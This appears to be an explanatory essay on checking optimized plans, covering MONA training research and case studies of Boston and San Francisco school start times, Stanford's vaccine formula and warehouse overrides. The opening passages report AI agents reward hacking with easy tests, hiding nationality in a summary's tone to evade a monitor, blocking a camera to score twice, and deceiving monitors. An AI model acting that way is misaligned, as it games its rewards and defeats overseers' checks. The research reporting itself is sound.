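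In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned one reward for valid tests, even if they were too easy, and another for code that passed them. Suppose easy and thorough tests both earn 1, but the code then earns 1 on the easy tests and 0.6 on the thorough ones. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, so it favours easy tests, which lead to a total of 2 instead of 1.6. MONA counts only the first reward when training the test-writing step, so it favours neither kind of test. In the experiment, ordinary training led to easy tests and poor programs with high measured rewards. MONA's measured rewards were lower, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests.

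In a second experiment, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. In the constructed data, nationality predicted the right decision perfectly. A monitor penalized any mention of it, but ordinary training taught the model to signal nationality through the tone of the summary. The summary was favourable for a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, but for an English teacher with the same finances, it stressed how little money was left. With MONA, changing the nationality didn't affect the model's decisions, and its score was about the best possible without that information.

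The third test used a small grid on which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game once it detected this, so an agent that blocked the camera could push in a second box and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) re-examines published data from a neural-network version of the test. In those data, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time after ordinary training. With MONA, it never cheated and did the intended task 99.9% of the time.

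These results depend on how approval is given. In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading each summary. The agent learned to influence that copy through tone, and the cheating returned. Approval has to depend on whether a step looks sensible to the overseer, not on the result it led to.

In the grid experiment, the approval came from an exact calculation of the intended behaviour, which real overseers don't have. Heath replaced that calculation with a simple model that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and an agent that usually fails has few chances to cheat. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether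 learned approval is safe.

Training with MONA also sacrifices good strategies that the overseer can't follow. Farquhar and colleagues cite a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn that move. In 2025, they advised developers to rely on better monitoring for now and to keep MONA for more capable systems, or for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable.

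### From mathematics problems to plans

MONA offers little protection against a bad roster, because an optimizer usually proposes the whole roster in one step. Farquhar and colleagues say the method can't prevent cheating within a single step, and they recommend making steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate. A manager could approve one shift at a time, but the shifts depend on each other. For example, giving each worker in turn the cheapest open shift can miss the roster with the lowest total pay.

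The requirement to ignore results also makes hidden costs harder to account for, since the taxi bill is a result. A manager who has seen a bill can use it to judge future rosters. But if the software fed each bill straight back into the optimizer's reward, training would again favour anything that kept bills low, including delaying them or moving them to another budget.

The prover-verifier games have a different limitation, which is that they require a known correct answer to every training problem. A solver can often supply that answer for a plan's stated objective, along with a certificate. Researchers could then train a model to present rosters so that a small verifier accepts true claims about pay and rejects false ones. But the correct answer for Ana, Ben and Chloe would be the optimizer's roster. A faithful translator would explain that roster clearly, and the verifier would accept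 it even though the taxi fare was still missing.

To make the verifier look for hidden costs, researchers would have to put them into the training problems. They could start with rosters whose full costs they know, remove one cost from the model, and reward the sneaky role for presenting the resulting plan convincingly. They would reward the verifier for rejecting plans that are bad once every cost is counted. The verifier would probably learn to question night shifts and long journeys if these were common in the training data, but it is unknown whether it would also notice an unfamiliar kind of omission. Kirchner and colleagues hope that training on varied problems with known answers will carry over to problems without them, but they trained on only one kind of problem.

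*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) comes closer to everyday work, using a game to train agents together with monitors on web search and online shopping. The agents deceived at first but learned to report faithfully, even when the monitor was smaller than the agent. A separate verifier assessed the monitor's claims, partly by matching text. This suits an agent that misreports what it found, because the evidence is in the record, but it could miss a fare left off a planner's sheet, since the rest of the sheet can still match the record perfectly.

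A trained checker would also need facts from outside the plan, as the small models did on the science questions. It could learn to request information about how each night worker gets home, but someone who knows would still have to provide it.

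## What happened to optimized plans in real organisations

Boston's public schools offer an unusually close comparison between a plan that took effect and one that failed. In 2017, MIT researchers optimized the district's bus routes and then its school start times. The district began using the new routes that autumn. In December, the School Committee, which governs the district, voted unanimously to change the start times, but the district shelved that plan about two weeks later.

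### Boston's bus routes

Before 2017, a team of ten took about 3,000 hours to draw up the routes by hand, according to *Optimized school bus routing helps school districts design better policies*, an account by INFORMS, the professional association for operations research. The MIT software routes 25,000 students in 30 minutes. *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) explains that the software first assigns each student to a stop near home. The software then designs several alternative sets of bus trips for each school, because the best set for one school may leave its buses badly placed for the next. Finally, it picks one set per school so that the whole city needs as few buses as possible.

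The software's routes needed 530 buses, compared with 650 for the manual ones. To make the transition easier, the district removed only 50 in the first year, about 7% of the fleet. This saved around $5 million that year, at most half of the estimated $10–15 million that the full reduction would have saved.

Approvers could check the main effects of the new routes with figures the district already collected. There were fewer buses, the average ride still took about 23 minutes, and the average walk to the stop did not get longer. The designers' model treated travel times as fixed, so they allowed for errors in their estimates by having buses arrive 10 or 15 minutes before school began, although unloading might take only three.

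Staff can also correct a bad route without discarding the whole plan. The district runs the software each summer and adjusts the routes by hand during the year, according to Route Fifty's *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses*. The school district in Columbus, Ohio, couldn't adjust routes quickly with AlphaRoute's software and went back to its previous system in the middle of the school year, Fortune (2023) reports. If staff can easily correct a plan, an approver doesn't need to find every fault before signing it.

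### What the start-time model counted

Start times affect the bus budget because one bus can serve several schools in a morning if they open at different times. These effects are hard to predict by hand. In 2016, according to INFORMS, a change to a single school's start time unexpectedly cost Boston more than $1 million. Recalculating the routes with an optimizer can reveal such costs before anyone approves the change.

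The MIT model chooses a start time for every school and minimizes

The total penalty is the sum of one penalty for each school, based on its time, and one for each pair of schools, based on their two times.

The first part can count the high-school students who would start too early. The second can measure how badly two schools' bus trips fit together. Officials set how much weight each objective gets.

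There are too many combinations to try them all, so the software re-optimizes a few schools at a time while the others stay fixed. If it works on groups of up to three schools, it stops when no change to three or fewer would improve the plan. A better plan might still exist, but it would have to change at least four schools at once. The method provides no lower bound, so it can't prove that a plan is optimal, although the district chose a scenario labeled "Optimal".

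The objectives came from a public consultation that began in 2016. The district wanted fewer high-school students to start before 8 a.m., since teenagers' body clocks make early starts unhealthy, and fewer elementary-school students to finish after 4 p.m. It also wanted to give priority to schools with many special-needs students, spend less on buses, and do all of this fairly.

The plan would have cut the share of high-school students starting before 8 a.m. from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary-school students finishing after 4 p.m. from 33% to 15%. Estimates of the saving range from $12 million a year (*Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*) to "up to $18 million" (Bertsimas and colleagues).

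### What officials and families saw

The researchers explored tens of thousands of trade-offs for the district. Their published sample compares scenarios by citywide figures, such as the share of students with early starts and a survey-based satisfaction score. Another chart shows how many more buses the district would need to raise that score. These figures were new to officials, but they don't show what happens to a particular family.

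Accounts differ on what the School Committee approved. Bertsimas and colleagues describe a policy that future start times should optimize measurable objectives, while Route Fifty describes a vote for the changes themselves. If the first account is right, the committee approved objectives rather than a plan, and its unanimous vote for later high-school starts and lower bus costs is weak evidence that anyone had checked each school's timetable.

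The district had held 17 community meetings and received more than 10,000 survey responses. But according to The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019), the consultation hadn't made clear how the new times would change students' days, and families had no chance to try out the model. Families objected when they saw the times for their own schools. The plan would have changed the times at about 85% of schools, by a median of one hour.

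The Dorchester Reporter's *Parents are pushing back on rescheduled school start times*, published that week, reports how parents at the Mendell Elementary School expected the change to affect them. The school would have finished at 1:55 p.m. instead of 4:10. One father, an attorney whose wife also worked, said that his five-year-old might have to spend 11 hours a day at school. He expected the extra after-school care to cost families thousands of dollars.

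The model's objectives counted the Mendell change as a success because it removed the school's students from the total finishing after 4 p.m. Finishing at 1:55 counted the same as finishing at 3:55, and moving some schools much earlier scored better because it saved money on buses. This resembles the result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in which an optimizer worsens whatever its objective omits. Here, families would have paid for part of the district's saving. If extra care cost a family $3,000 a year, 4,000 such families in this district of more than 54,000 students would together have spent $12 million, equal to that estimate of the district's saving.

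This cost was foreseeable. Ito writes in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* that the researchers and the district knew some families at every school would be unhappy. They could have added constraints to prevent extreme cases, such as schools finishing at 1:30 p.m. But they did not expect so much anger, and the figures they used to compare plans left out what families would have to spend.

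Parents at the Henderson School, which teaches children with special medical needs alongside others from kindergarten through high school, found a different kind of fault. The district had promised exceptions for schools with many medically fragile students and wanted high schools to start later, yet the plan would have moved Henderson's start from 8:30 to 7:15. This was possibly because the model treated special needs as an objective, which it could trade off against other objectives, while parents understood the promise as a rule. An approver who wants a promise kept in every case should ask for it as a constraint.

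On its website, the district suggested ways to cope, such as after-school programmes, letters to employers and transfers to other schools, but did not offer to recalculate a single school's time. More than 8,000 people signed a petition, and on 22 December the district shelved the plan. The superintendent wrote in a letter quoted by WGBH, a Boston public broadcaster, that the changes had disrupted family schedules more than intended.

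### The gains that Boston gave up

The designers argue that the protest preserved an unfair schedule. Elementary schools in richer neighbourhoods tended to start later, with a correlation of 0.78 between household income and start time. Route Fifty reports that 10% of white students started before 8 a.m., compared with 30% of black students. Under the existing times, 39% of white students started in the popular slot between 8 and 9 a.m., and white students were the only group for whom this slot was the most common. The new plan would have raised the share to around 54% in every major racial and ethnic group.

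The MIT team showed Ito a photograph of the protesters. Nearly all were white, although white families made up only about 15% of the school population. Ito had signed a newspaper article criticizing the city's process, but later concluded that the plan was better overall than the existing times. He suggests that families who would have gained probably paid less attention. The earlier survey may have had a similar bias, since schools with more disadvantaged students had lower response rates.

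But two civil-rights organisations, the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People and a lawyers' group, also opposed the plan, arguing that poorer households have less flexibility and would find it harder to adjust. The equity figures counted how many students in each group would get a popular start time. They didn't measure how hard it would be for a parent with fixed working hours to cope with an unpopular one. A plan can therefore distribute good start times equally and still be harder on poorer families.

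It is unclear whether the plan Boston rejected was a good one. Judging it would require weighing the health benefits, bus savings and fairer distribution against the disruption and the cost of care, and none of these accounts includes an estimate of the cost of care. Neither the committee that approved the plan nor the district that dropped it made that comparison.

Better explanations might not have saved the plan, since some families would have been worse off no matter what the district told them. In 2018, the *Boston Globe* used data from the MIT team to publish an interactive simulation that let readers explore the trade-offs. Ito thinks it would have been extremely useful at the start. It could have shown families why high schools needed later start times, but a parent using it would still have had to bring up the cost of after-school care.

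### San Francisco let officials search for themselves

In December 2020, San Francisco's school district asked Arthur Delarue, one of the Boston designers, for help with its start times. California had passed a law requiring later starts for older students. Delarue worked with Zhen Lian and Sébastien Martin, who was also on the Boston team. Their 2025 study, *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, describes the project as the first optimization-driven change of school start times in the United States.

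The researchers used a simpler estimate of bus costs, so their software could produce a schedule in tens of seconds, compared with 30 minutes in Boston. They used a technique called modelling to generate alternatives to produce a few thousand varied schedules that would keep the bus budget under control. According to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue works, they then put the schedules into a Google spreadsheet. Officials ticked boxes for the constraints they wanted, and the spreadsheet showed the best schedules that met them.

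The spreadsheet let officials test changes themselves, and more often. An official who noticed that nearby schools finished at awkward times could add a constraint and see the result immediately, instead of explaining the concern to the researchers, waiting for a new plan and then discovering what else was wrong with it. The team also built a mathematical model of two groups that depend on each other's work. They concluded that reducing this dependence matters more than making either group faster, so better interactive tools are a better investment than faster algorithms.

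The district chose start times of 7:50, 8:40 and 9:30. Its announcement (SFUSD, 2021) groups 127 schools by how much their start times would change, which allows a rough comparison with Boston.

| | Boston | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Schools with a new start time | 85% | 62% |
| Median change | 1 hour | 15–30 minutes |
| Time to compute a schedule | 30 minutes | Tens of seconds |
| Expected yearly saving | $12–18 million | $3 million |
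| Outcome | Shelved in December 2017 | In use from August 2021 |

The San Francisco median includes schools that didn't change. Among those that did, the median was 40–50 minutes, so the difference from Boston may be smaller than it looks.

The actual saving was nearly $5.5 million a year, well above the district's forecast. That saving is measured against the old schedule, not the cheapest possible one, so it doesn't show how much the district gave up by choosing from plans that were good enough.

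The officials made the choice, and the district surveyed elementary-school families and staff the following spring. A majority approved of the changes, according to INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025). Georgia Tech's *Surprise?* (2023), a student's analysis of 6,304 responses, reports less enthusiasm. Average satisfaction was 3.26 on a scale from 1 to 5, ranging from 4.09 among parents who got their first choice of start time to 1.84 among those who got their third. San Francisco's plan also left some families dissatisfied, but it stayed in place.

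### What two cities can prove

San Francisco shows that officials can use an optimizer to find a schedule that a large district will put into practice, but not that the spreadsheet made the difference. The law required San Francisco to act, while Boston could keep its old times. San Francisco's changes were also smaller, and its schools had been teaching online during the pandemic, so many families had no current routine to lose. Any of these differences might have been enough to explain the outcome, and we can't separate their effects by comparing only two cities.

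The researchers' own explanation, given in *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026), is that people in Boston felt excluded. The paper also tests a possible replacement for the spreadsheet, in which a language model discusses start times with a user and runs the optimizer. The test users were also language models, playing principals, parents and officials. Each had a hidden formula that scored any schedule for ten schools.

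In nearly 3,500 conversations, the system found the best schedule for the simulated user 65% of the time, compared with 17% when the user had to explain everything in one message. This supports the idea that one round of consultation isn't enough. But the simulated users' formulas already contained everything they cared about, so the experiment can't show whether seeing a proposed schedule would remind a real parent of a drawback nobody had mentioned.

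Case studies also depend on who writes them, and members of the two design teams wrote most of the detailed accounts of Boston and San Francisco. The Boston team ended its first paper by hoping that optimization would free leaders from "the political whims of special interest groups". After the San Francisco project, Delarue said that it matters more to let people who know the district explore what is possible. His change of mind deserves weight because it goes against a researcher's natural interest in better algorithms, but it is still one participant's judgement.

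### A readable formula at Stanford

In December 2020, Stanford Medicine allocated its first COVID-19 vaccines using a points formula, not an optimizer. It scored each employee and offered the first 5,000 doses to those with the highest scores. Only seven of these doses went to its more than 1,300 residents and fellows, the doctors in training who were treating many of the COVID-19 patients.

*MIT Technology Review* analysed the formula that month and reported that it gave points for age, for how common the disease was among staff in the same job and department, and for categories in state guidelines. Residents are mostly young, so they got fewer points for age. They also move between departments, and their representatives said residents had no assigned location to enter into the calculation. The formula counted infections among colleagues but not contact with infected patients, and that contact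 was the main reason to vaccinate residents early.

Anyone at the hospital could have followed the arithmetic, but to see the fault, an approver had to know how the formula would treat an empty field, or apply it to the staff list and count the doses for each group. Goerigk and colleagues' claim that simple rules make faults immediately apparent to non-experts therefore needs a qualification. The count would have taken minutes, and an approver would have needed no explanation to see the problem with 7 doses for residents and fellows.

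The residents' representatives wrote to the hospital's leaders that they had been told of an error found on the Tuesday, and of a decision not to revise the allocation before its release on the Friday. If so, someone noticed the error in time, and the final failure was one of authority rather than of checking. A checkable plan protects people only if someone who finds a fault can stop it. After residents protested, Stanford apologised and promised to revise the plan.

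### When people override the software

Organisations rarely set school timetables or allocate vaccines, but people in warehouses and shops receive a computer's recommendations every day. Researchers therefore have enough cases there to measure what happens when people depart from the recommendations.

*Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studied packing at the warehouses of Alibaba, a Chinese online retailer. Software assigns items to boxes and sets the packing order to waste as little space as possible. Workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages. Some had information the software lacked and had found a better solution. Others found the instructions too difficult to follow exactly. Overall, the departures made packing slower.

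The researchers built a model to predict when a worker would switch to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance instead of trying to make workers obey. In an experiment that randomly assigned orders to the new or the old software, switching fell from 29.5% to 23.8% of the targeted packages, and packing them took 4.5% less time. The old instructions hadn't accounted for the time a person needs to fit everything into a tight box. The workers' overrides revealed this omission, even though many individual overrides were inefficient.

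A firm that treats overrides only as disobedience would lose this information. But copying every override into the software would reproduce people's errors along with their knowledge.

At the fashion retailer Zara, managers can accept or change the software's recommended clearance prices. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, studied seven clearance campaigns. Managers followed the software more often when it predicted that a product would sell out before the campaign ended. The researchers think this is because managers watched stock and sales more closely than revenue, which the software was designed to increase. A manager who wants to clear the shelves will cut a price even when selling fewer items at a higher price would bring in more money.

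Two changes that drew managers' attention to revenue increased both revenue and their use of the recommendations. UCLA Anderson Review notes that only the information on the screen changed, not the optimization. Many of the earlier overrides therefore probably came from disagreement about the goal. Showing the goal more clearly helps when the software is optimizing for the right one. In Boston, where the objective omitted a cost, the same approach could have made officials more confident in a faulty plan.

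People are not especially good at judging when to override an algorithm. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, a summary of 39 studies in the journal *Management Science*, describes three experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people forecast demand with an algorithm's help. Participants tended to mix their own estimate with the algorithm's in fixed proportions, whether or not they had information that it lacked. They therefore relied on the algorithm too much when their own information was valuable and too little when it wasn't.

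The planner's sheet gives a cost of 180 for the new roster, but a manager who remembers the taxi expects 210. If the manager always gives their own estimate a quarter of the weight, they arrive at 187.5. This is below the 190 for last week's roster, so they sign, even though their own estimate is above 190.

In the same experiments, telling people which inputs the algorithm used reduced the problem. If the planner's sheet had a line that read "costs included: pay", the manager would know that the taxi fare was missing and that they should add it in full. The participants were forecasting demand rather than approving schedules, so the benefit for approvers is still a guess, but a firm could test it at almost no cost.

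### Correcting the inputs instead of the plan

People can sometimes improve a plan by changing what goes into the model. In a field experiment at an American chain of car-parts shops, Kesavan and colleagues let staff adjust the demand forecasts that an inventory algorithm used. According to the *Introduction to the Special Issue*, this raised profits by an average of 4.92%. The gains were largest for products with high margins or little sales history and for those from large suppliers. Judgement probably helps most with new products because the algorithm has few past sales to learn from.

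Changing an input also lets the software recalculate everything that depends on it. A manager who moves Ana off the night shift by hand has to find a replacement. If the manager instead adds her fare of 30 to her night pay, the optimizer returns the cheapest roster with that fare included, and next week's roster will account for it too.

NASA gave the people who plan the work of its Mars 2020 rover, Perseverance, a tool called Crosscheck for correcting the rover's schedules. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, 2020) describes how it works. Operators give a scheduler a list of activities, such as taking photographs or driving, along with constraints on when each can happen and what it needs. If the scheduler leaves an activity out, Crosscheck identifies the constraints responsible and suggests which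 ones to relax. This works like a contrastive explanation, except that it gives the operator a change to make before running the scheduler again.

Agrawal and colleagues point out that a missing constraint is usually easier to find than an unnecessary one. If the scheduler puts an activity at an impossible time, an experienced operator can see the mistake on the timeline and work out which constraint is missing. An unnecessary constraint can keep an activity off the timeline entirely, which leaves the operator nothing to inspect, so Crosscheck concentrates on those cases. Spotting an impossible time still requires knowing what the rover can do, much as a bad start time was obvious to a parent who had to collect a child at 1:55.
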